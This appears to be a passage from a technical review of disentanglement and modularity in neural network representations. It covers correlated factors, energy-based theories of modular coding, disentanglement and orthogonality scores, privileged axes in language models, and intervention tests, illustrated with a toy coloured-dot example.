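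With few exceptions, the methods made the random draws uncorrelated. But researchers normally use the means as the representation, and in many models the means were much more correlated than the draws. For some methods, stronger regularisation increased the correlation between the means. Noise in the draws can hide this correlation. For example, if two means have variances of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and each draw adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9, the draws have a correlation of only 0.09.

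One method, DIP-VAE-I, directly penalised the covariances of the means and kept them low. It still scored about the same as the other methods on every measure of disentanglement except one, where it scored lower. Keeping correlations between units low did not make the units match the factors noticeably better.

Such measures compare the units with the true factor values. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023) explain in *DCI-ES* why a code can predict the factors accurately and still score poorly. If every unit is an equal blend of all the factors, a linear readout can recover each factor perfectly, but the disentanglement score is 0, the worst possible. The rotated code of the dots would get this score.

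In the study by Locatello and colleagues, the random seed affected the scores more than the choice of method did. The method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores, the method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. When they chose a setting by its score on one measure and one dataset, then applied it to a different measure and dataset, it did at least as well as a random choice in only 52.7% of trials.

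These scores describe the methods of 2020. Theorists have since looked for assumptions that could replace statistical independence. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) studies data in which small changes to different factors move the observation in perpendicular directions, and examines when this property is enough to identify the factors without labels. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also gives conditions that do not depend on how the factors are distributed.

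A third paper, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), distinguishes whether separate training runs arrive at the same representation from whether that representation matches the true factors. Applying ICA to a trained representation removes much of the remaining difference between runs, but recovering the factors requires further assumptions about how the data arose. Finding the same independent units in ten networks is therefore evidence of a stable solution, though those units may not match the true factors.

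### Training on correlated factors

When the factors are correlated, rewarding independence works against a modular code. Suppose the training data are the correlated dots, 40% of them red-left and 40% blue-right. A model with independent latent units, one for colour and one for position, would generate each kind of dot 25% of the time. It cannot match the data unless its units mix the factors. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that, for smooth codes, a model whose latent variables are independent can perfectly fit data whose true factors are not independent only if its code is entangled.

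Their experiments, with 4,260 models in all, show that entanglement grows with the correlation between factors. They scored how hard it was to separate object size from viewing angle in the latent units. The score was 0.08 when the two factors were uncorrelated, 0.13 with a weak correlation, and 0.26 and 0.38 with stronger ones, so the models still separated weakly correlated factors. Even a strongly entangled model could generalise to combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training data, reconstructing them successfully.

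A little supervision corrected much of the problem. With labels for 100 images, a linear correction lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave a perfect disentanglement score, regardless of how strong the correlation was, even though the pairs were not labeled with the factor that had changed.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to find concepts in language models, also mix correlated factors, at least in small simulations. In a toy model with five features from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the autoencoder could activate an average of 1.8 units per input instead of the correct 2.0. Four of its units then absorbed part of the fifth feature. The absorbed part had the same sign as the correlation between the features and vanished at zero correlation. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), autoencoders with too few units merged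 correlated features, while those with enough units learned the true features despite the correlation. Correlated data therefore cause mixing in combination with a particular training objective or a shortage of units, not on their own.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaces independence with the weaker requirement that every value of one unit can occur with every value of another, however rarely. To measure violations, the researchers list all combinations of the values the units take and find the one farthest from its nearest actual activity pattern.

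In the separate code this distance is 0, even on the correlated dots, because all four combinations occur. Each rotated unit takes the values −√2, 0 and +√2, but only four of the nine possible combinations occur, and the farthest missing one is 1.41 from the nearest that does. The measure therefore favours the separate code on data where ordinary correlation favours the rotated one. However, u2 and u3 also score 0, so the measure cannot settle every case.

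The new penalty helped considerably in practice. On a standard set of images of 3D shapes, the median disentanglement score of a common VAE fell from 70.7 to 38.0 (out of 100) when one factor was correlated with all the others in training. Adding the penalty raised the first score to 91.2 and the second to 63.5.

### Why the corners of the data matter

Roth and colleagues built their requirement into the training objective. Dorrell and colleagues found that a similar condition determines whether each unit encodes its own factor in networks trained without that requirement, provided that activity cannot be negative and is penalised for the energy it uses. They studied a linear autoencoder whose hidden units must encode the factors perfectly while minimising the average squared activity plus a penalty on the squared weights.

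Consider one unit that mixes two factors, and two modular units that could replace it:

mixed: z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

modular: z′ = w₁s₁ + b′ and z″ = w₂s₂ + b″

Each bias (b, b′ or b″) raises a unit's activity just enough to keep it from going below zero:

b = −min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂), b′ = −min(w₁s₁), b″ = −min(w₂s₂)

If the factors have a mean of zero, the average squared activity of a unit is its variance plus its squared bias. The variances of s₁ and s₂ contribute equally to both options and cancel, so the mixed unit uses less energy if:

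b² + 2w₁w₂ cov(s₁, s₂) < b′² + b″²

For the four equally common dots with both weights equal to 1, b′ and b″ are both 1. The blue-right dot has the lowest value of both factors, so the mixed unit needs a bias of 2. Its squared bias is 4, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for the modular pair. Since the covariance is zero, the modular pair has the lower penalty. In general, when both terms reach their lowest values on the same stimulus, b = b′ + b″, and the square of a sum of positive numbers is larger than the sum of their squares.

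Mixing the two factors in one unit uses less energy when blue-right dots never occur. Suppose the dots can also be purple or in the middle, both coded as 0, which gives nine kinds of dot. When all nine occur, the mixed unit s1 + s2 + 2 has an energy (average squared activity) of 5.33, and the modular pair has 3.33. Without blue-right dots, the lowest value of s1 + s2 rises from −2 to −1, so the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1 and its energy falls to 2.5. The modular pair with the lowest energy is then 1 − s1 and 1 − s2, which respond most to blue dots and right dots, now rarer, and its energy is 2.75.

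| Stimuli | Correlation of colour and position | Energy of the mixed unit | Energy of the modular pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| four dots, equally common | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| four dots, 40/10/10/40 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 4 |
| nine dots, equally common | 0 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| nine dots without blue-right | −0.23 | 2.5 | 2.75 |

In the second row, a unit that responds to the difference s1 − s2 has a penalty of 4.8, which is still more than 4. As long as all four corner dots occur, no mixed unit has a lower penalty at any correlation short of ±1. In the last row, a correlation of −0.23 is enough to favour mixing because it comes from a missing corner.

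A single mixed unit cannot encode both factors, so this comparison alone does not determine the best code. Dorrell and colleagues prove that checking the comparison for every choice of weights is enough. If the modular units always use less energy, splitting any mixed unit saves energy. If some mixed unit uses less energy than the modular units, a network with a modular code can save energy by turning small parts of its modular units into a weakly active unit of that kind. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't affect the result, because a modular code already minimizes the penalty and a small step away from that code adds almost nothing to it.

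The same condition can be stated geometrically. Each factor's sign is first chosen so that its lowest value is no farther from the mean than its highest. If every stimulus is then plotted as a point with its factor values as coordinates, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The lowest value of each factor and the covariances between factors define an ellipse around the mean, and the best code is modular exactly when this ellipse fits inside the hull. For the four equally common dots, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which just fits inside their square. Without the blue-right dot, the ellipse for the other eight reaches 0.95 towards the missing corner, past the edge of the hull at 0.88.

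### Removing corners and adding correlations

The proof covers linear autoencoders, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether non-linear networks follow the same pattern. In one task, the network received a 9 × 9 image with a single bright pixel and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. The hidden layer had 25 ReLU units, with penalties on activity and weights. To measure modularity, the researchers calculated how much information each unit carried about one factor, given the other. This prevents a unit that encodes only one factor from appearing to encode both when the factors are correlated.

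The units separated the two factors when all 81 combinations were equally common. The researchers then made the factors dependent in different ways. Removing combinations from one corner mixed the units heavily, although a single missing combination was not enough. Duplicating combinations along the diagonal, which correlates the factors but keeps every corner, caused much less mixing for the same mutual information, as did removing combinations from the middle of the diagonal. The same pattern appeared in an autoencoder with three factors and in a network trained on realistic images with six factors.

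Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce two cosine waves at once. When one frequency is twice the other, the waves are uncorrelated over a full cycle, but they never reach their lowest values together, because cos 2t is +1 whenever cos t is −1. The networks mixed these waves within individual units, as the theory predicts. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the waves came arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and each unit encoded only one wave. The same happened for ratios such as 3:2, although the researchers have only a partial proof for such ratios.

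The theory may also explain two puzzling recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain area that tracks an animal's location. Cells there mixed location with reward when the rewards were always in the same places, but encoded only location in an experiment that also included randomly placed rewards. In a simulation, the network's units stayed modular unless every room had fixed rewards.

### The assumptions behind the result

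Perfect reconstruction is the assumption most likely to fail in a trained network. Under it, rare data points matter as much as common ones. Dorrell and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the four corners of a square, with one corner making up only 1% of the data. With a high penalty on errors, the network learned a modular code. With a lower penalty, it reconstructed the rare corner with some error and mixed the factors. The result also depends on the form of the energy penalty. If the penalty is on the sum of the network's activities instead of the sum of their squares, a mixed code can have exactly the same energy penalty as a modular one.

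The original theory also assumes that the network receives the factors without overlap. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theory to inputs in which the factors are linearly mixed. When two factors affect the input in overlapping ways, the shape of the ellipse changes. This overlap can make a network mix factors it would otherwise separate, or do the reverse.

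The argument about biases applies only when a unit's activity can't fall below zero. In the pixel task, networks without the non-negativity and energy constraints had mixed units even when the two factors were independent. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) compares two activation functions in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks: softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, and tanh, whose output can be negative. For two tasks with no computation in common, 74% of the softplus units specialised in one task, compared with 30% of the tanh units. The tanh networks still separated the tasks to some extent, but in rotated subspaces instead of separate units. These results fit the theory, although the two functions also differ in other ways, such as the upper limit on tanh.

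Requiring activations to be non-negative also creates exceptions to the earlier result that a similarity matrix cannot reveal how single units are tuned. Adding 1 to each unit of the separate code gives the patterns (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Any rotation of these points about the origin makes some activation negative, unless it only relabels the units. *Convex Efficient Coding* proves that if the tuning curves are different enough from each other, the dot products between patterns determine the curves completely, except for the order of the units.

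For the dots, this requires the dot products of the raw activations. An RDM of distances is not enough because it does not record where zero is, so the rotated square can be shifted until all its activations are positive.

### What a correlated pair of units may mean

In a network with non-negative units and an energy cost, a correlation between two units may simply reflect the training data. The units may also mix factors, or they may be near-copies of each other, as dropout tends to produce. Three pairs of units show the difference when colour and position have a correlation of 0.6 in the data:

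| Pair of units | Correlation on these data | Correlation when all four dots are equally common | Units that change with colour alone | Units that change with position alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 (modular) | 0.6 | 0 | first | second |
| s1 and s1 + s2 (mixed) | 0.89 | 0.71 | both | second |
| s1 and a copy of s1 (redundant) | 1 | 1 | both | neither |

A researcher cannot infer the cause from the size of the correlation, because a noisy copy could also have a correlation of 0.6. Balancing the stimuli removes the correlation only from the modular pair, so a researcher has to change one factor at a time to tell mixing from redundancy. The redundant units do not respond to position, so treating them as one colour unit loses no information, but the second unit of the mixed pair cannot be labelled with a single factor.

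## Tests that use known factors, subspaces and interventions

A researcher who knows the factor values of every stimulus can distinguish a mixed unit from a redundant one, which is impossible from correlations alone. Disentanglement scores use those values to assess how individual units encode the factors. Other measures use them to find the subspace that encodes each factor, regardless of how individual units encode it. Interventions test how the activations affect the rest of the network.

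### Scoring single units

The disentanglement and completeness scores test whether a code is modular. Both use a probe, a separate model that learns to predict every factor from the layer's activations. Eastwood and colleagues define the scores from a table R, in which the entry Rᵢⱼ is the importance of unit i for predicting factor j. With a linear probe, Rᵢⱼ can be the absolute value of unit i's weight for factor j, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights for that factor, so each column adds up to 1.

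Disentanglement measures how far each unit serves a single factor. Dividing every row by its total gives shares Pᵢⱼ, and the score of unit i is:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

Here K is the number of factors. The score is 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score averages the unit scores, weighting each by the unit's share of the total importance. Completeness measures how far each factor depends on a single unit. It applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of units as the base of the logarithm.

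In the code with units s1 and s1 + s2, dividing the second unit by √2 gives both units a variance of 1. The probe can read colour from the first unit alone. Position is √2 times the second unit minus the first, so the second unit has an importance of 0.59 for position and the first has 0.41.

| Unit | Importance for colour | Importance for position | Disentanglement | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
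| s1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| (s1 + s2)/√2 | 0 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.29 |

The layer's disentanglement is 0.71 × 0.13 + 0.29 × 1 = 0.38. But the scores of the individual units seem reversed, since the unit that responds only to colour scores 0.13 and the mixed unit scores 1. This is because the importances describe how a probe decodes the factors, not what each unit responds to. The probe uses the pure colour unit to cancel the colour in the mixed unit, so the pure unit matters for both factors. A researcher who wants to label individual units should therefore also change one factor at a time and see which units respond.

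| Units | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| u1 and u2 | 1 | 1 |
| r1 and r2 | 0 | 0 |
| u1, a copy of u1, and u2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| s1 and (s1 + s2)/√2 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| u2 and u3 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

The third row assumes that the probe divides its weight equally between the two copies. Redundancy then lowers completeness but leaves disentanglement at 1, whereas mixing lowers both. The pair in the last row, position and "matching", would pass any test of independence. Its scores are low because the researcher has named colour as a factor, and a probe needs both units to determine colour.

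That probe also has to be non-linear, because colour is the product of u2 and u3. Eastwood and colleagues therefore also score how accurately the best probe predicts the factors and how complex the probe has to be. The units are the factors themselves, except for their order and signs, if a linear probe of the kind above makes no errors, there are as many units as factors, and disentanglement and completeness are both 1.

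### Matching single units to neurons

The same idea works without factor labels if a second system takes their place. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective area of IT cortex, made while two macaques viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on mirror images of nearly the same photographs. A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder with extra weight, β, on the part of its training objective that keeps the latent units independent.

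For each neuron, a regression predicted the firing rate from the latent units. The neuron's alignment score was high if one latent unit had most of the regression weight. This makes the score similar to completeness, with neurons in place of factors. It does not penalise a latent unit for matching many neurons.

Higgins and colleagues compared the β-VAE with four kinds of control:

- Small subsets of the neurons, scored against the full population, gave a ceiling. They did not reach the maximum of 1, because many neurons have similar responses. The β-VAE's scores did not differ reliably from this ceiling (p = 0.43).
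- Artificial neurons, each a weighted average of the real ones, gave much lower scores.
- Rival models included a large face-recognition network, ordinary autoencoders, PCA, ICA and a handcrafted model of face perception. All of them scored significantly lower.
- Random weights as sparse as the β-VAE's also scored lower, so sparseness alone did not explain the match.

Across 400 β-VAEs, the alignment score, which measures how closely latent units match single neurons, had a correlation of 0.96 with a measure of disentanglement that requires no labels.

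The control with artificial neurons is weaker than it appears. The artificial neurons were weighted averages of real neurons, and the weights were all positive, so the averages resemble each other. Even if the real neurons were independent, two such averages would have a correlation of about 2/π, or 0.64. The recombination therefore changed the distances between faces as well as the axes, whereas a rotation would have changed only the axes.

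The match also covers only part of what the neurons encode. A single latent unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the handcrafted model for only about 10% of the neurons. The latent units also lack clear names. When 300 people chose a label for each of one network's 11 units from 17 options, an average of 32% chose the most popular one, compared with 12% expected by chance. The study is good evidence that the two systems share axes, but weaker evidence that people would recognise each axis as a factor.

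### Are single-unit axes privileged?

An axis is privileged if it has a property that a randomly rotated axis would lack. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested for such axes in vision and hearing. They found axes that were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between networks and brains. RSA with Euclidean distances cannot detect this agreement.

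De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, extended the test to 12 language models from six families. They studied the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and updates. Their method matches each unit of a target system to the model unit that correlates best with it on training sentences, then measures the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after random rotations of the model's activations, and again after a rotation chosen to maximize the score.

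The dots show how to read the three scores. Suppose the targets are colour and position, and a network uses the separate code rotated by 20 degrees. Each factor then has a correlation of cos 20° = 0.94 with its best-matching unit. The average over all rotations is 0.90, and the best rotation gives 1, so the units' own axes are better than random ones but not the best possible. Each unit still mixes the two factors, since it is 0.94 times one plus or minus 0.34 times the other, so a code can have privileged axes without being modular.

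Randomly rotating the axes lowered the average correlation between matched units of different language models from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small, but it appeared in all 12 comparisons. In two sets of brain recordings from people reading sentences, random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other.

Two networks could share the same mixed units, so agreement between them does not show that their axes are meaningful. De Varda and colleagues therefore also used labelled linguistic features as targets, including grammatical correctness and ratings of words for emotion and sensory qualities. The original axes again did better than random ones on average, by 0.018 to 0.054, though up to a quarter of the models showed no advantage on a given kind of feature. The best rotation did better still on every target, usually by a wide margin.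 Most of the structure relevant to these features therefore lies along directions that do not align with any single unit.

Training produced most of the effect. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 after. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that privileged axes emerge from the constraints of the task. De Varda and colleagues point out that the formal version of this argument requires each unit to have its own nonlinearity, which units in the residual stream lack. They suggest that the training algorithm, Adam, may be responsible because it scales the update of each weight separately.

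De Varda and colleagues note that Khosla and colleagues' vision networks came much closer to the best rotation than the language models did. This may be because a language model has to represent many more kinds of structure in the same hidden state. For a researcher who wants to label units, single units in a language model are worth examining, but a search restricted to them would miss most of what the layer encodes.

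### A subspace for each factor

If a code is orthogonal but not modular, the researcher has to find the subspaces first. Shai and colleagues could do this because they had built the five hidden processes behind their training data. At every point in a sequence, they could compute what an ideal observer would know about the state of each process. For a process with three hidden states, this is three probabilities that add up to 1, so two numbers are enough to specify it. The other kind of process in the experiment also needs two numbers. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, whereas a table of probabilities for every joint state has 3⁵ = 243 entries and takes 242 dimensions.

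The same count applies to the dots. An observer who is unsure which dot is present needs three numbers to give the probabilities of the four kinds, but only two to give the probabilities of red and left. The two numbers are enough if colour and position are independent given the evidence so far. If the observer has learned only that the dot is "matching", it is either red-left or blue-right. The probabilities of red and left are then both ½, and these two numbers don't show that colour and position are linked.

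Shai and colleagues first fitted a linear regression from the transformer's activations to the ideal observer's probabilities for each process, and it recovered the probabilities for all five. This shows that the activations encode the information linearly, but not that the processes occupy separate subspaces. For example, in the code with units s1 and s1 + s2, a regression recovers both factors exactly, although their directions are 45 degrees apart.

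To find the subspaces, the researchers varied one process while holding the outputs of the other four fixed. They subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting, pooled the results over many settings, and took the directions with the most variance. They then measured the overlap between every two subspaces A and B:

overlap(A, B) = (1/d) Σᵢ cos² θᵢ

Here d is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the θᵢ are the principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one subspace contains the other. The overlap between the colour and position directions is 0 in both the separate and the rotated code, and ½ in the code with units s1 and s1 + s2.

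The leading two dimensions of the five subspaces overlapped substantially in untrained networks, and these overlaps fell markedly over training, so training did separate the processes. A low overlap after training would not show this by itself, because two random planes in a 120-dimensional residual stream have an expected overlap of only 2/120, or 0.017.

Shai and colleagues also counted the dimensions needed to cover 95% of the variance. The five subspaces needed 14 in total, and all the data together needed 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. This comparison is a weaker test than they suggest, because dimensions also add up for subspaces that are not orthogonal, such as two lines at 45 degrees, which together span a plane.

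### Correlated factors in separate subspaces

In the second experiment, the processes formed a chain and their states were correlated across sequences. But they were independent given the symbols seen so far, so using separate probabilities for each process still lost no information.

The dots can have the same structure. Suppose some clues make the observer 90% sure of red and 90% sure of left, and other clues make it 10% sure of each. The two probabilities rise and fall together across clues. But after any one clue, the probability of a red-left dot is the product of the two, 0.81 or 0.01, so the observer doesn't need a joint table.

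The transformer again used about 10 dimensions for 95% of the variance, and regression again recovered each process. But the evidence for orthogonality in the chain is indirect, because the published overlap measurements cover only the independent processes, and it is not straightforward to vary one process in a chain while holding the other four fixed.

The principle does not depend on this experiment. On the correlated dots from the first section, the separate code still represents colour and position at right angles, with an overlap of 0, although its units have a correlation of 0.6 and a linear CKA of 0.36. A test of independence would correctly reject it, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that the factors share a subspace.

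In the third experiment, separate probabilities for each process were not enough to describe the observer's beliefs. The researchers replaced each symbol with a random one with probability ε. The observer cannot tell whether a symbol is real, but a real symbol carries information about all five processes. Beliefs about the processes therefore become linked, as colour and position do for an observer who knows only that a dot is "matching".

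At every noise level, up to ε = 0.5, the transformers first compressed their activity to about 10 dimensions. With little noise they stayed there, but with more noise they later added dimensions, which improved their predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards separate representations even when these reduce accuracy. Finding separate subspaces in a trained network therefore does not prove that the factors are separate in the data. A cutoff at 95% of the variance can also exclude joint information in the remaining 5%, where a factor that matters for behaviour may lie.

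### Factorization and importance-weighted orthogonality

Shai and colleagues knew exactly how their data arose. For images, Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, vary one property of a scene at a time, such as the lighting or the pose of an object. They then measure how much of the resulting activity falls where the other properties have their effects:

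factorization = 1 − (variance from the factor inside the other factors' subspace) / (all variance from the factor)

Averaging the responses over the factor of interest and keeping the directions that hold 90% of the remaining variance gives the other factors' subspace. A separate score, invariance, measures how little the factor changes the activity. The distinction is useful because a layer can keep a factor from interfering with the others either by not responding to it or by encoding it in its own subspace.

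Lindsey and Issa presented 4,000 images to many vision networks. Factorization of background, lighting, pose and viewpoint was higher in the last layers of trained networks than in an untrained network. Networks with higher factorization also tended to predict brain activity and behaviour better, across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans. Networks with greater invariance to pose and viewpoint did not consistently do so. These results are correlations. Lindsey and Issa also stress that factorization can arise from units that each encode a single factor, from separate regions or from units that mix factors.

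Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, approach the subspaces from the side of the reader. For each factor, they train a series of networks to predict it from fewer and fewer dimensions of the layer. The rise in error when a dimension disappears gives that dimension's importance, α. Importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO) compares the dimensions bₗ of one factor with the dimensions bₘ of another:

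IWO = 1 − Σₗ Σₘ √(αₗαₘ) (bₗ · bₘ)²

The importances of each factor's dimensions add up to 1, so importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO) is 1 if two factors' dimensions are orthogonal and 0 if they have the same dimensions with the same importances. In one simulation, five factors each depended on two of ten units. A random rotation lowered disentanglement from 0.99 to 0.21, but IWO stayed at 0.98.

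With linear readers, the measures give these results for the dots:

| Units | Disentanglement | Factorization | IWO | Do squared distances add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 and u2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| r1 and r2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| s1 and (s1 + s2)/√2 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.67 | no |
| u1, u2 and u3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

None of the three scores detects u3, the unit for "matching". The probe and the readers work without it, because u1 and u2 already encode colour and position. Lindsey and Issa's averaging removes it, because at either position u3 is +1 for one colour and −1 for the other. Only the check on squared distances shows that the effect of colour depends on position.

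Factorization and IWO can also give conflicting results. Suppose a layer has the units s1, s2 and 5(s1 + s2), where s1 is colour and s2 is position. Changing either factor mostly changes the third unit's activity, so factorization is only 0.08. But IWO is 1, because readers can take colour from the first unit and position from the second. Factorization depends on where a factor causes the most change in activity, and IWO depends on where a reader can find the factor. Calculating factorization requires stimuli in which one factor changes at a time, while IWO requires labels and enough data to train the readers.

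Geyer and colleagues compared the scores of 2,160 autoencoder representations with how well other models could predict the factors from them. For logistic regression, which can use any direction, the average correlation between performance and IWO ranged from 0.44 to 0.88 across types of autoencoder, compared with 0.07 to 0.73 for disentanglement. Disentanglement predicted performance more reliably than IWO for random forests, which split the data on one unit at a time. Whether alignment with single units matters therefore depends on which model uses the representation.

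### Changing one group at a time

All these measures describe activations. To test whether two groups are functionally independent, a researcher has to change one of them in the running network and measure each output separately. A simple version has four steps:

1. Run the network on a stimulus and record its outputs.
2. Replace the activations of one group with those from another, randomly chosen stimulus, and leave all other units in the layer unchanged.
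3. Let the later layers run, and measure the change in every output.
4. Repeat this for many stimuli, and then for every other group.

The resulting table has one row per group and one column per output. Suppose the next layer reads colour and position from the signs of the dots' codes, and guesses when the signal is zero.

| Replaced activations | Colour accuracy | Position accuracy |
|---|---|---|
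| none | 100% | 100% |
| u1 (separate code) | 50% | 100% |
| u2 (separate code) | 100% | 50% |
| r1 (rotated code) | 69% | 69% |
| r1 + r2, leaving r1 − r2 unchanged | 50% | 100% |

Replacing a single rotated unit damages both outputs, but replacing the activity along the colour direction damages only the colour output. The intervention can therefore test subspaces as well as units. Both selective rows of the separate code are necessary, because if replacing u2 were the only test and it damaged only position, position might simply be easier to damage.

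Flesch and colleagues found this two-way pattern when they silenced the units for each of two tasks. Results in language models are less clean. Steering had side effects in a 2025 experiment by Mueller and colleagues, which showed that units can do well on a label-based score and still fail the test of functional independence.

De Varda and colleagues cite other studies in which researchers remove selected units to test what they contribute. In one 2025 study, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that language models use the same units for different types of syntactic agreement. If so, removing those units to change one type of agreement is likely to disturb the others.

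How a researcher groups the units also matters. Lange and colleagues found that groups based on activations had little in common with groups based on effects, so groups with independent activity may be poor candidates for separate control.

### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can put the network in a state that no stimulus produces, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. This is a serious objection to strong steering. In the earlier example of a stray connection, the next layer reads position from the sign of u2 + ½u1. Replacing u1 with its value from another dot never changes the position reading, but raising u1 above 2, twice its normal maximum, makes the network output "left" for every dot.

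Both results are correct. Colour and position are functionally independent within the normal range of activation but not under strong steering. Explaining ordinary behaviour requires the first result, while anyone who plans to steer the network needs to know the second. Mueller and colleagues set each unit to five times its highest normal activation, so some of their side effects may come from connections that have no influence on ordinary inputs. Repeating the test at several strengths would show where the side effects begin.

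Removing a unit raises the same problem. If a colour unit takes only the values 1 and 3, then 0 is outside its range, and its mean, 2, is within the range but is a value the unit never takes. This objection applies less to the silencing by Flesch and colleagues, because the task-specific units were already inactive during the other task.

Replacing a unit's activation with its value from another input avoids impossible values but can still create impossible combinations. Suppose red-right dots never occur and the other three kinds are equally common. The next layer could read position from the sign of u2 + 1.5u1 + 1, which is correct for all three. If the researcher replaces u1 with its value from a random dot, one trial in nine combines red with right, which never occurred in training. The network wrongly reports "left" on those trials, so position accuracy falls to 89%.

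Choosing the replacement only from dots in the same position removes these errors. It also weakens the test, because every dot on the right is blue and its colour can no longer change. When factors are strongly correlated, a researcher may have to choose between using unfamiliar combinations and running a test that covers very little.

### Backup pathways

The opposite error is to conclude that a group has no role because removing it does no harm. Suppose the layer has two copies of the colour unit and the next layer reads colour from the sign of their sum. Setting either copy to zero leaves the sign unchanged, so accuracy stays at 100%, but removing both lowers accuracy to 50%.

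Networks trained with dropout are especially likely to have such near-copies. Clustering the units by correlation first puts the near-copies in the same group, so the researcher can remove them together. This doesn't help if the backup computes the same factor from different evidence. Removing groups in pairs can reveal such a backup, and six groups have only 15 pairs, but a factor with three pathways would survive the removal of any two.

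A graded measurement is more sensitive than accuracy. Setting one copy of the colour unit to zero reduces the sum from ±2 to ±1, which halves the colour signal but leaves every answer correct. A later layer might restore the signal to full strength, and the final output would then be unchanged. To detect this, the researcher has to record the intermediate layers during the intervention.
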